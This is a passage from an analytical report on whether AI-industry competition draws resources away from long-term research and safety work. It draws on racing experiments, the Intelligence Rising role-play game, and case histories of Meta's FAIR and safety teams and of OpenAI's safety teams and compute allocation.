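The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the title. Its evidence for the first link is also limited because every participant had a rival. To find out whether competition itself makes people less careful, researchers would need a second group who faced the same choices alone, with a prize that didn't depend on beating anyone.

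### Patent races and tournaments

Earlier experiments give little support to the idea that the competitor who is behind tries hardest. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested an economic model of firms that invest over several stages to win a patent. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but investment rose with progress in general, which the model did not explain. Leaders did not invest more than rivals who were fairly close behind. Zizzo found only limited support for the theory.

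In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) varied whether players started ahead, behind or tied. Tied players made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least.

The difference from the 2026 experiment probably comes from the cost of catching up. In a patent race, catching up means investing more, so a player who expects to lose has good reason to save the money. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the faster option immediately paid more. An AI company that falls behind could both spend less on a race it expects to lose and do less thorough testing of the agents it still sells.

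Studies of tournaments examine risk more directly. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) uses results from professional biathlon, where shooting hastily saves seconds but a miss brings a penalty. Both the number of competitors and how close they were in standing affected risk-taking, and more intense competition led athletes to take higher risks. These results are better evidence than an online game can provide about experienced people with a lot at stake, although a biathlete's mistake mostly hurts the biathlete.

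*Gambling in risk-taking contests*, by Embrey, Seel and Reiss, examines when people stop a project that is losing value on average. If pay depends on beating others, a manager has a reason to continue, because a lucky recovery could still win and a small loss is no better than a large one. Participants in the experiment did take risks. A team whose agent keeps failing its safety tests may be similarly tempted to continue towards a launch.

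In a laboratory experiment, Filippin and Gioia (2018) found no increase in people's appetite for risk after they had competed. Competition made participants slightly more cautious, but not significantly so. Men who lost a tournament became significantly more cautious than men who received the same low payment by chance.

These findings are compatible because the biathlon and project studies measured risks that help someone win, while Filippin and Gioia measured risks taken after the contest. Competition may make particular risks more rewarding without changing people's general taste for risk. That would also explain why the gambles in the 2026 experiment predicted so little. If the same holds inside companies, appointing more cautious executives would help less than changing what executives gain by launching first.

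### Role-playing exercises

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox) introduced a game meant to train AI developers and policy staff and to explore how AI might develop. The game became *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

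Teams play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team divides its research capacity among projects and chooses up to two other actions, without knowing what its rivals are doing that turn. It can keep some decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

The game is also relevant to the second link because players divide up resources. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Those pursuing the most advanced AI put most of their capacity into making it more capable, then hurriedly funded the missing safety research near the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Some teams paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. But no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator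 explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

At least 39 of the games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Many players were aware of AI safety concerns, and teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was. If anything, these players should have been more willing than most people to wait.

But the game's rules produced some of this behaviour. Its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Teams also often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting would have left them no time to win, whereas a real company that delays a launch can still launch next month.

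The three facilitators also designed the game, ruled on players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in their standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these sources of bias. The games are a useful source of ideas about how safety work gets postponed, but they can't show how often that happens in companies.

### From players to companies

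In the 2026 experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI agent can also harm customers and strangers. People might be more careful if their choices could cost somebody else money, and experimenters could test this by having setbacks reduce a payment to a third person or a charity.

Each player also made decisions alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2. In an AI company, several people have to be persuaded before a rival's launch leads to a change of plan, and some of them may have the job of objecting. *Intelligence Rising* usually had two or three players to a team, which allows some argument but doesn't reproduce a safety department that can refuse to approve a product.

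The experiment also left out reputation and regulation. Players were anonymous and raced only once, so a careless player had no future customers to lose. The role-playing games did include governments, but those governments usually reacted to problems after the companies had created them.

Finally, the players knew more about each other than AI companies do, because their screens showed whether the opponent had chosen Safe or Unsafe. A company can see that a rival has launched an agent early, but it usually can't see how much testing the rival did. It may therefore cut its own tests to match a rival that has only found a faster way to run them.

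## Meta: a long-term research lab and its product teams

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has reorganised its AI work repeatedly since 2022. Most of the changes affected its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), once among the best-known places in industry for long-term research. Company leaders usually have to explain such changes to their employees, so outsiders can compare the reasons Meta's leaders gave with what happened next.

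Meta's history is mainly evidence about the first two links, how rivals' moves affect a company's priorities and how those priorities affect how it allocates resources. It is weaker evidence about safety work, because Meta kept its Responsible AI staff in a separate organisation from FAIR. Even a steep decline at FAIR would not mean that Meta tested its products less.

### FAIR before ChatGPT

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded the research lab FAIR in December 2013 to do open research. In *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, Goldman (2025) quotes a researcher who left in 2021 as recalling that people could pitch a project to their manager "and just do it". Some of the results still reached products, including tools that tag friends in photos and help moderators find hate speech.

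In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and gave most of the teams to product groups. FAIR moved to the research arm of Reality Labs, the division that works on virtual and augmented reality. Meta (2022) explained that the central organisation had struggled to integrate its work deeply enough into products. Jerome Pesenti, who had led that organisation and planned its break-up, left the company. Meta promised that FAIR's mission would stay the same and required the product groups to keep advancing AI, not just maintain existing systems. But according to Goldman, the move prompted many FAIR researchers to leave.

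Meta moved FAIR in June 2022, almost six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November, so competition over chatbots and agents can't explain the move. Meta was already trying to bring its AI teams closer to its products, and critics who date FAIR's troubles from ChatGPT place their start too late.

### Who would build Llama

At first ChatGPT improved FAIR's standing. Meta seemed to have fallen far behind, and in February 2023 FAIR researchers published Llama, a freely available language model that could compete with other companies' models. They released Llama 2 in July.

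By then the team was already breaking up. The first Llama paper had 14 authors, and more than half of them left Meta within six months of its publication. Goldman cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that many of them left after a fight over computing power with another Meta team, whose competing model the company later abandoned. That team also did research, so this fight was not between research and a product. Two of the researchers who left founded Mistral AI, a French company that now competes with Meta for staff.

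In 2023 Meta also set up GenAI, a product group for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A GenAI team took over Llama after the second version, and FAIR lost most of its role in the work. In January 2024 Meta put FAIR and GenAI in one larger group, which a former FAIR leader called a "blow". Meta told Goldman that close cooperation between the two teams improved coordination and sped up decisions.

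The order of events supports a link between competition and the reorganization. Meta created the product group after ChatGPT's success, and Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* describes the 2023 reshuffle as an attempt to speed up. The lab that had created Llama also lost the authority to decide how the model would develop.

The amount of computing power that moved is harder to establish. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR received less than the generative-AI teams, but Meta refused to confirm or deny this, saying it does not comment on how it allocates computing power. Training a large language model takes far more computing power than most research projects, so a smaller share for FAIR could reflect either neglect or a sensible division of work. A better test would be to compare how many FAIR projects Meta turned down or delayed for lack of chips before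 and after 2023.

Meta also closed its protein-folding group in 2023, during company-wide layoffs. The group used AI to predict the shapes of proteins, which is valuable to biologists but has no obvious use in a social network or a chatbot. The layoffs make cost cutting at least as good an explanation as competition. Still, Meta chose to cut this group while building up another for generative AI.

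### The dispute over FAIR's decline

Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced in early April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. The Associated Press's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025) noted that her departure came during a period of intense competition. Pineau told Goldman that the time was right for her personally and that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research. She did not cite competition as a reason for leaving.

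Goldman interviewed seven former Meta employees that month, and one said FAIR had been "dying a slow death". Several others agreed that Meta had steadily moved resources from open-ended research to products. LeCun, who was running the lab until Meta found a successor to Pineau, called the period "more like a new beginning". He argued that because GenAI now handled products, FAIR could return to advanced machine intelligence (AMI), his term for machines that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as people and animals do.

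LeCun's argument is reasonable. FAIR's researchers had spent part of 2023 building a model that Meta urgently needed, and giving that job to someone else should have freed them for slower work. Holmström and Milgrom's case for separating measurable from unmeasurable work also supports this arrangement. But it works only if the lab keeps enough staff and chips of its own, and if its leaders judge it by something other than its usefulness to the next product. LeCun gave no figures for staff or chips.

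The former employees' accounts have weaknesses too. People who have left a lab are more likely to be unhappy with it than people who stayed. One of the researchers Goldman quotes left in 2021 and another in 2023, so neither was there when FAIR merged with GenAI.

Not all of Goldman's interviewees objected to the change. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR, called the return to product building a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, thought companies should give universities money for fundamental research and keep their own labs close to their products. Another former FAIR researcher expected exploratory research to come back soon because companies would need the next wave of ideas. March's theory that improvement tends to crowd out exploration gives less reason to expect this.

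### Llama 4 and the superintelligence lab

Meta released Llama 4 on a weekend in early April 2025, just after Pineau's announcement. GenAI, not FAIR, had led the work on it. Critics thought Meta had rushed the release and shared too little about the model, and they suspected the company of inflating the test scores. They also saw signs that Meta was falling behind DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models. By May, Meta had reportedly delayed a larger model called Behemoth (Nusca, 2025).

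Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, split the company's AI organisation into two teams at the end of May. One would handle the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other, AGI Foundations, would handle the Llama models and longer-range work on reasoning and voice. Cox wrote that the structure would give each group "more ownership" and make it less dependent on others, and Axios reports that Meta hoped smaller teams would develop products faster. FAIR stayed outside both teams, though a multimedia group moved from FAIR to AGI Foundations. Nobody lost their job, so the split had little direct effect on long-term research.

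That structure lasted about five weeks. On 30 June Zuckerberg moved the products, the foundation models and FAIR into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in almost every intellectual field. He chose Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead it. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg told staff he was committed to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". He also presented the change as a response to faster AI progress generally, but the quoted words show that Meta's position in the race mattered to him.

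Wang reorganised the new labs in August 2025. A small team called TBD Lab would train the large models, working alongside a product group, an infrastructure group and FAIR. Analysts cited in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) said investors mainly wanted better products that would sell more advertising. In an email described by American Bazaar, Wang acknowledged that reorganisations are disruptive but argued that Meta needed this one to reach superintelligence faster. FAIR would become an "innovation engine" whose research fed directly into the labs' training runs.

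That job differs from the one LeCun had described in April. A researcher who supplies improvements for a training run works to another team's schedule. Ideas that might help in five years are then harder to justify than a data-filtering method that will help next month. Wang's instruction may have left room for both kinds of research, but it gave FAIR's managers a reason to prefer work that Meta could use soon.

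On 22 October 2025, Meta announced that it would cut about 600 jobs in FAIR and in its AI product and infrastructure teams. Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reports that the cuts spared TBD Lab. Wang said the cuts would speed up decisions, writing in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025) that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to reach one. Meta had promised $72 billion of AI investment that year, so it was not short of money for AI overall. R&D World relays another explanation from people who spoke to CNBC, who said that colleagues thought the AI unit was "bloated" and that FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing power.

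Product teams lost people in the cuts too, so this wasn't simply a shift from research to products. Until early 2025, authority was moving from FAIR to the people building generative-AI products. That summer, it began moving from both to the group training the next frontier model. That group ultimately serves products, but its immediate task is to catch up with other companies' models.

Headcount alone would have hidden this shift, because it would have suggested that FAIR was still Meta's top priority. Goldman cites a Financial Times figure of about 1,000 employees at FAIR in April 2025. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) puts the core group behind Meta's models at fewer than 200 people, and probably closer to 100.

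### LeCun's departure and FAIR in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, named after the goal he had set out for FAIR seven months earlier. His departure does not necessarily show that the former employees had been right all along. In April he had defended an arrangement in which GenAI built products and FAIR worked on advanced machine intelligence, but Zuckerberg replaced it in June. Wang gave FAIR a new role in August, and the job cuts followed in October. LeCun may have correctly judged what the original arrangement made possible but mistakenly expected Meta to keep it.

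He also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to FAIR's budget. He had long doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was now spending enormous sums on them. He might have left over that disagreement even with all the chips he wanted, so his departure is only modest evidence that FAIR lost resources. It is better evidence that research leaders had little power to protect a long-term programme when the chief executive changed direction, since even a founder of the lab chose to pursue the programme elsewhere.

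FAIR itself continued to operate. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes a two-day summit in October 2026 at which FAIR presented work on the brain, chemistry and mathematics. The lab released a faster version of a model that simulates atoms and raised the target for an open collection of brain recordings from 15,000 hours to 25,000. It also presented a library of more than 45,000 computer-checked mathematical definitions and results.

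Little of this work has an obvious use in a chatbot or an advertising business, so FAIR was still doing long-term research a year after the cuts. The former employee who spoke of a slow death was wrong if he expected the lab to close soon. But Meta wrote the account to promote its work, and it contains no figures for FAIR's staff or computing power. Any work FAIR was doing for the training runs would also not have appeared at a summit on science.

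FAIR's choice of subjects fits Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's finding that companies do less research when rivals' inventions draw on the results. OpenAI or Google would gain little commercially from Meta's free model of drug crystals, but a free improvement in training methods could help them overtake Meta. Competition could therefore leave a lab with plenty of open research while pushing it out of the subjects closest to the company's main products. This is an inference from the subjects FAIR chose to present, and Meta has said it works on them for their scientific benefit.

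### Was Llama 4 the real cause?

Llama 4's weak reception is the best alternative explanation for what Meta did in 2025. Exame reports that Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama when he contacted Wang that April. Two days after they spoke, Wang sent a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta. On this account, Zuckerberg replaced the leadership of a failing project, as he might have in any part of the business.

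The explanation fits events well from the spring of 2025 onwards, but not the 2022 break-up, the creation of GenAI or the 2024 merger, which all came before Llama 4. Pineau also announced her departure before the release, although she may have known that the model was in trouble.

The disappointment with Llama 4 was also tied to competition, because critics judged the model against DeepSeek and other rivals. The same model would have impressed them two years earlier. The earlier reorganisations may have contributed to the failure, since most of the original Llama authors had left and FAIR no longer led the work. But a rushed schedule or poor management inside GenAI could have produced the same result, and outsiders have no good way to tell these causes apart.

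Meta also reacted differently from the trailing players in Kassab and Xie's patent-race experiment, who made the least effort. Meta increased its spending after it fell behind. It expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Exame, and can draw on a very profitable advertising business to pay for it. A start-up in the same position would probably have had to give up or sell itself, so Meta's history may be a poor guide to smaller companies.

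Disagreement about science explains part of what happened. LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed about large language models, and TBD Lab's training runs are a research bet as well as a step towards products. Poor management also explains part of it. In a little over three years, Meta moved FAIR to Reality Labs, merged it with GenAI, put it into the superintelligence labs and then gave it a new role. Researchers might well leave a lab that is reorganized so often.

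Most of this competition was over language models and chatbots, not agents, which became a more explicit priority in 2026. In March, Meta hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up that helps people build agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). In July, Meta Superintelligence Labs released a model built for agent tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes it as much better at coding and at using tools and computers. The changes before 2026 therefore show how Meta responds to AI competition in general, but can't show that agents in particular drew resources away from FAIR.

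### Where the safety work went

Some of FAIR's research helped with safety, most clearly the methods that Meta used to find extremist content and hate speech. The 2022 reorganisation moved Responsible AI, the organisation that dealt with harms from Meta's AI systems, to the Social Impact team. It also moved the teams that used AI to protect Meta's users into product engineering, along with those working on recommendations and advertising.

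Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving some members to the generative-AI product group and others to infrastructure projects. Meta said it wanted to "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies". ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* criticises the decision but concedes that placing such specialists in product teams makes some sense.

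But the dispersal also removed a team that could have raised objections from outside the product groups, and it came in the same year that Meta created GenAI. It therefore bears on the third link more directly than anything that happened to FAIR. It is unclear how much safety work the former members went on to do, since an infrastructure job could mean building tools to monitor models or just keeping the chips running.

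Meta also changed how it reviews the risks of new products. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people (WYSU, 2025). Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people still handled "novel and complex issues".

That October the company cut more than 100 employees from its risk team, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Integrity at Meta covers problems such as violent content and false information. But CPO Magazine reports that Meta dismissed or reassigned at least 100 people. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer, told staff that automated reviews were more accurate and reliable than manual ones.

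Rob Sherman, who leads privacy compliance and AI policy at Meta, had said in June that one automated tool only flagged a product's legal and policy requirements, saving time for the people who still made the decisions about risk. If Protti and Sherman are right, Meta could review as many products as before with fewer people and miss nothing important. The company could test this by giving human reviewers a random sample of the automated cases and counting how often they disagreed with the automated decisions. This test would matter most for agents, because a new agent can combine familiar features, such as email access and the ability to make payments, in ways that no earlier review considered.

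Neither Protti nor Sherman gave competition as a reason for the change. A company might automate routine compliance work because software is cheaper than staff. The cuts are evidence that Meta assigned fewer people to product review, but weak evidence that competition was the reason.

In June 2026, however, Meta seemed to put more into safety work when it hired Virtue AI's three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of their team. The start-up made tools that attack an agent to find its weaknesses and tools that restrain it while it runs. An internal memo quoted by Axios described safety and reliability as "foundational" as Meta built "increasingly capable agents". Axios connects the hiring with wider concern about AI safety after Anthropic released and then withdrew its latest models. On that reading, a rival's trouble led Meta to spend more on safety, whereas critics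 of competition usually describe it as leading companies to spend less.

Li and Song reported to Nat Friedman, who ran products at the superintelligence labs, while Koyejo reported to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Most of the new agent-security leadership was therefore under the person responsible for selling the agents, and FAIR had a small part of the work.

The arrangement lasted about four months. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting the team go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed the decision to clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned". He added that the superintelligence labs remained focused on safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and the risks of frontier models.

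Stone's explanation is plausible. Founders of a small company often find it hard to work inside a large one, and because Meta had hired the team as a group, one quarrel could more easily end the whole arrangement. But "work styles" could also cover a dispute about how long a test should take or who could stop a launch. Outsiders can't tell which it was without knowing what the team asked for and what Friedman or his colleagues refused. Meta lost experienced agent-security specialists, but their departure isn't evidence that it skipped any test as a result.

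It is also unclear who took over the work. The superintelligence labs build the models, and Stone described safety as part of their job. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* reports on another group, set up in March 2026 to speed up improvements to the models. The group reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and has a team for tasks, data collection and evaluations. An evaluation of whether an agent completes more tasks is not a safety test. The same people could run both, but the group's stated purpose gives them more reason to measure task completion.

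Meta has a written safety framework and delayed a Muse model in 2026, so it was still willing to delay a release for safety. But when it launched its Muse Wonder models for agents, it left the detailed safety report for later, according to Mesazhi's *Meta lanson modele të reja të inteligjencës artificiale*. Customers could therefore start using the models before outsiders could read what Meta's testers had found or learn which of its many teams had done the testing.

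## OpenAI: research, safety teams and the ChatGPT business

OpenAI began as a research lab and released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview. Unlike Meta, which built its research lab inside a profitable advertising company, OpenAI has no older business to fund it. When a rival releases a better model, OpenAI therefore risks losing both customers and the investors who pay for its chips.

Some OpenAI researchers say this pressure has led the company to shift computing power from other long-term research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Some safety staff say it has led the company to put launches ahead of caution. Since 2024, OpenAI has disbanded at least three teams that worked on the risks or social effects of advanced AI. The company rejects both complaints. As at Meta, the effects on long-term research and on safety work have to be judged on separate evidence.

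### The code red

In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint of a February 2026 Financial Times report. Google had released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models that run ChatGPT.

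The code red is good evidence that a rival's product changed OpenAI's priorities, since Altman declared it soon after Gemini 3 came out and it concerned ChatGPT, which competes with Gemini. But one person said OpenAI had been winding down projects unrelated to language models over the past year, so the code red probably sped up a shift in resources that had already begun.

The pressure continued in 2026. Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). OpenAI's rose from $24 billion to about $40 billion by August, though the two companies count revenue differently. Altman told employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and OpenAI closed its video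 app, Sora. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science programme, announced in April that they were leaving, according to Forlini's *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026).

In November OpenAI also broke up its robotics team. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over the research, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over the applied work and hardware. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, OpenAI said its general models can now handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. Some evidence supports this. In a simulation study by the chip maker Nvidia, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51% for the leading specialised models. But OpenAI was also reallocating computing power while it sought new funding and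 prepared to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to break up the team too.

The code red was mainly about a chatbot, but the ChatGPT business soon included agents. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its coding agent, Codex, into the ChatGPT desktop app and introduced an agent for office work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. After that, focusing on ChatGPT partly meant focusing on agents. A source told Axios for *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that Brockman, who had taken over the product business, was building a leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic among business customers.

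### How researchers get computing power

OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and for access to the technology they need before they can start a large experiment. In 2024 the company reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter, and a team that needed more before the next review could ask for "flex" capacity, as Kahn (2024) explains in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

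Several people close to the company told the Financial Times that executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted them too little to show whether an idea worked. Too small a grant can do as much damage as a refusal. For example, a researcher who needs 1,000 chips for a month to test an idea might get only 200. The experiment then gives an unclear result, which weakens the researcher's next application, while a colleague improving the current model can show a gain within days.

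The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected, although they made products. OpenAI was therefore favouring language models over everything else, rather than products over research. Meta made a similar choice in the summer of 2025, when it prioritised the group training its next frontier model over both FAIR and the product teams.

Chen rejected the employees' account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, and that researchers had themselves started hundreds of projects exploring questions beyond any single product. He added that putting research into use improved it by providing faster feedback.

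Chen and the employees could both be right, because much research on language models is also long-term. Chen's own example was a plan to build an automated researcher. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of every 100 chips go to long-term research and 55 of those run experiments on language models. Most computing power would then go to long-term research, as Chen says, but researchers with other long-term ideas would have to compete for the remaining five chips. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how it divided its chips before and after the code red, with language models as a separate category. It could also publish how many applications it refused in each category.

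The employees spoke anonymously, and ten people are a small part of the company. Chen spoke on the record but gave no figures. Still, the employees described a specific pattern of refusals, and Chen's general statement about the total doesn't contradict it. Research outside language models probably did lose computing power, but it is much less clear whether long-term research as a whole did.

Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, questions whether OpenAI needs the best model. She argues that its advantage now lies in the habits of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. If she is right, OpenAI could have kept its slower projects going and fallen behind Gemini for a few months without serious harm, but Altman evidently didn't want to take that risk.

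### Why Jerry Tworek left

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. He had led work on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He now wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to learn from new data without losing what it learned before, and said he was leaving to explore research that was hard to do there.

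People close to Tworek say that he asked for more staff and computing power, that OpenAI's leaders refused, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute say it was also scientific, because Pachocki doubted Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising.

The chip allocation doesn't show which account is right, because a better language model is both a research result and an improvement to ChatGPT. Pachocki could have refused the request for purely scientific reasons and still have sent the chips where the sales staff wanted them.

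Competition may also affect how willing a company is to fund research that could fail. A chief scientist who gives an idea a one-in-ten chance might approve a small trial when the company is well ahead but refuse one when a rival has just overtaken it, even if his scientific opinion is the same. Checking whether this happened would require Tworek's earlier applications. Competition would be the better explanation if Pachocki had supported the same idea in early 2025 and changed his mind in December. If he had already turned it down in early 2025, the code red would explain little.

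Continual learning is relevant to the agent business because an agent that remembered how a customer's accounts department works, and improved with practice, would be worth more than one that starts from scratch each day. Competition over agents could eventually make companies more willing to fund research on continual learning, but only once someone has shown that it works.

The Financial Times also names Tom Cunningham and Andrea Vallone among those who left over the change in strategy, but their reasons had little to do with computing power. Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that OpenAI's economic research was drifting from impartial work towards work that promoted the company.

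Vallone led research on model policy at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" job, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The job may have conflicted with OpenAI's commercial interests, since attached users use a product more, or the problem may just be very hard. Vallone did not comment. Of the three departures, only Tworek's is direct evidence of a dispute over resources.

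### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI had refused computing requests from its own safety researchers well before Gemini 3. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

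OpenAI's promise of computing power to the team was ambiguous. If all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, five units a year for four years, or one or two units a year at first and most of the 20 in the final year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team three to six units over three years and still owed it at least 14. The promise was also based on a fixed amount, so as OpenAI bought more chips, the team's share of the company's total would have shrunk even if OpenAI delivered in full.

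About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. Senior executives routinely rejected its requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that means 1% to 2% of the July 2023 total per year, it fits the loosest reading of the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, long before any larger allocation would have been due.

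The team still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of computing power had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Fortune (2025), he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. Altman and Brockman replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and put more weight on examining models under development than on theories about future ones.

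Their answer describes a change in the kind of safety work OpenAI does. The Superalignment team studied systems that didn't exist yet, so closing it could reduce long-term safety research without shortening any tests of products about to launch, as March's theory predicts.

Leike's statement suggests that the focus on products caused the team's shortage of computing power, but office politics probably contributed. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after that. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, in which case the conflict over Altman can't fully explain the shortage.

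OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it would reassign them, and folded their work into its wider research (Fortune, 2024). Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, another senior researcher, followed in August. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident OpenAI would do well without him (Fortune, 2024). By a former researcher's count, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by then (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

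These departures weakened OpenAI's safety research more than the industry's, because people who join a competitor often continue the same work there. Not every resignation therefore means that safety work was lost. However, this continued work does little for OpenAI's customers if the specialists who know its models best now work on another company's.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led it, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved its work into other teams. He thought the remaining gaps in readiness were large enough to justify spending the rest of his career on AI policy. Closing the team removed a group whose job was to give OpenAI's leaders an answer they might not like, but it is little evidence of how the company allocated computing power, since policy advice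 needs hardly any.

OpenAI had set up Mission Alignment a month earlier, under Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gizmodo treats the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which did technical research on controlling AI, but Mission Alignment was concerned with OpenAI's purpose. The closure of Mission Alignment was therefore a much smaller loss to technical safety research than the team's name might suggest.

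OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. He had little to manage without a team, but he may have left for personal reasons.

Nobody has shown that a rival's launch caused either closure. Competition was intense for almost all of the period after 2022, so the timing of the closures is weak evidence of a link. Small teams without a product are easy to close in any reorganisation, and AGI Readiness had also just lost its leader.

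### One executive for research and safety

A larger change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving and Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, until then head of alignment and a vice-president of research. Glaese became vice-president of research and safety, which *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes as a new job. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

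PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo to staff in which Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter and that coordinating safety was harder than ever. So OpenAI's own head of research connected faster releases with a strain on safety work. He didn't write that rivals had set the pace, or that testing had become less thorough. He presented the merger as a remedy that would give safety staff an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches.

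The essay *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* criticizes OpenAI's chain of command, in which safety teams report to Glaese and she reports to Chen, whose main job is to produce better models. A tester who wants to delay a launch may have to persuade both executives, each of whom would have to explain the delay.

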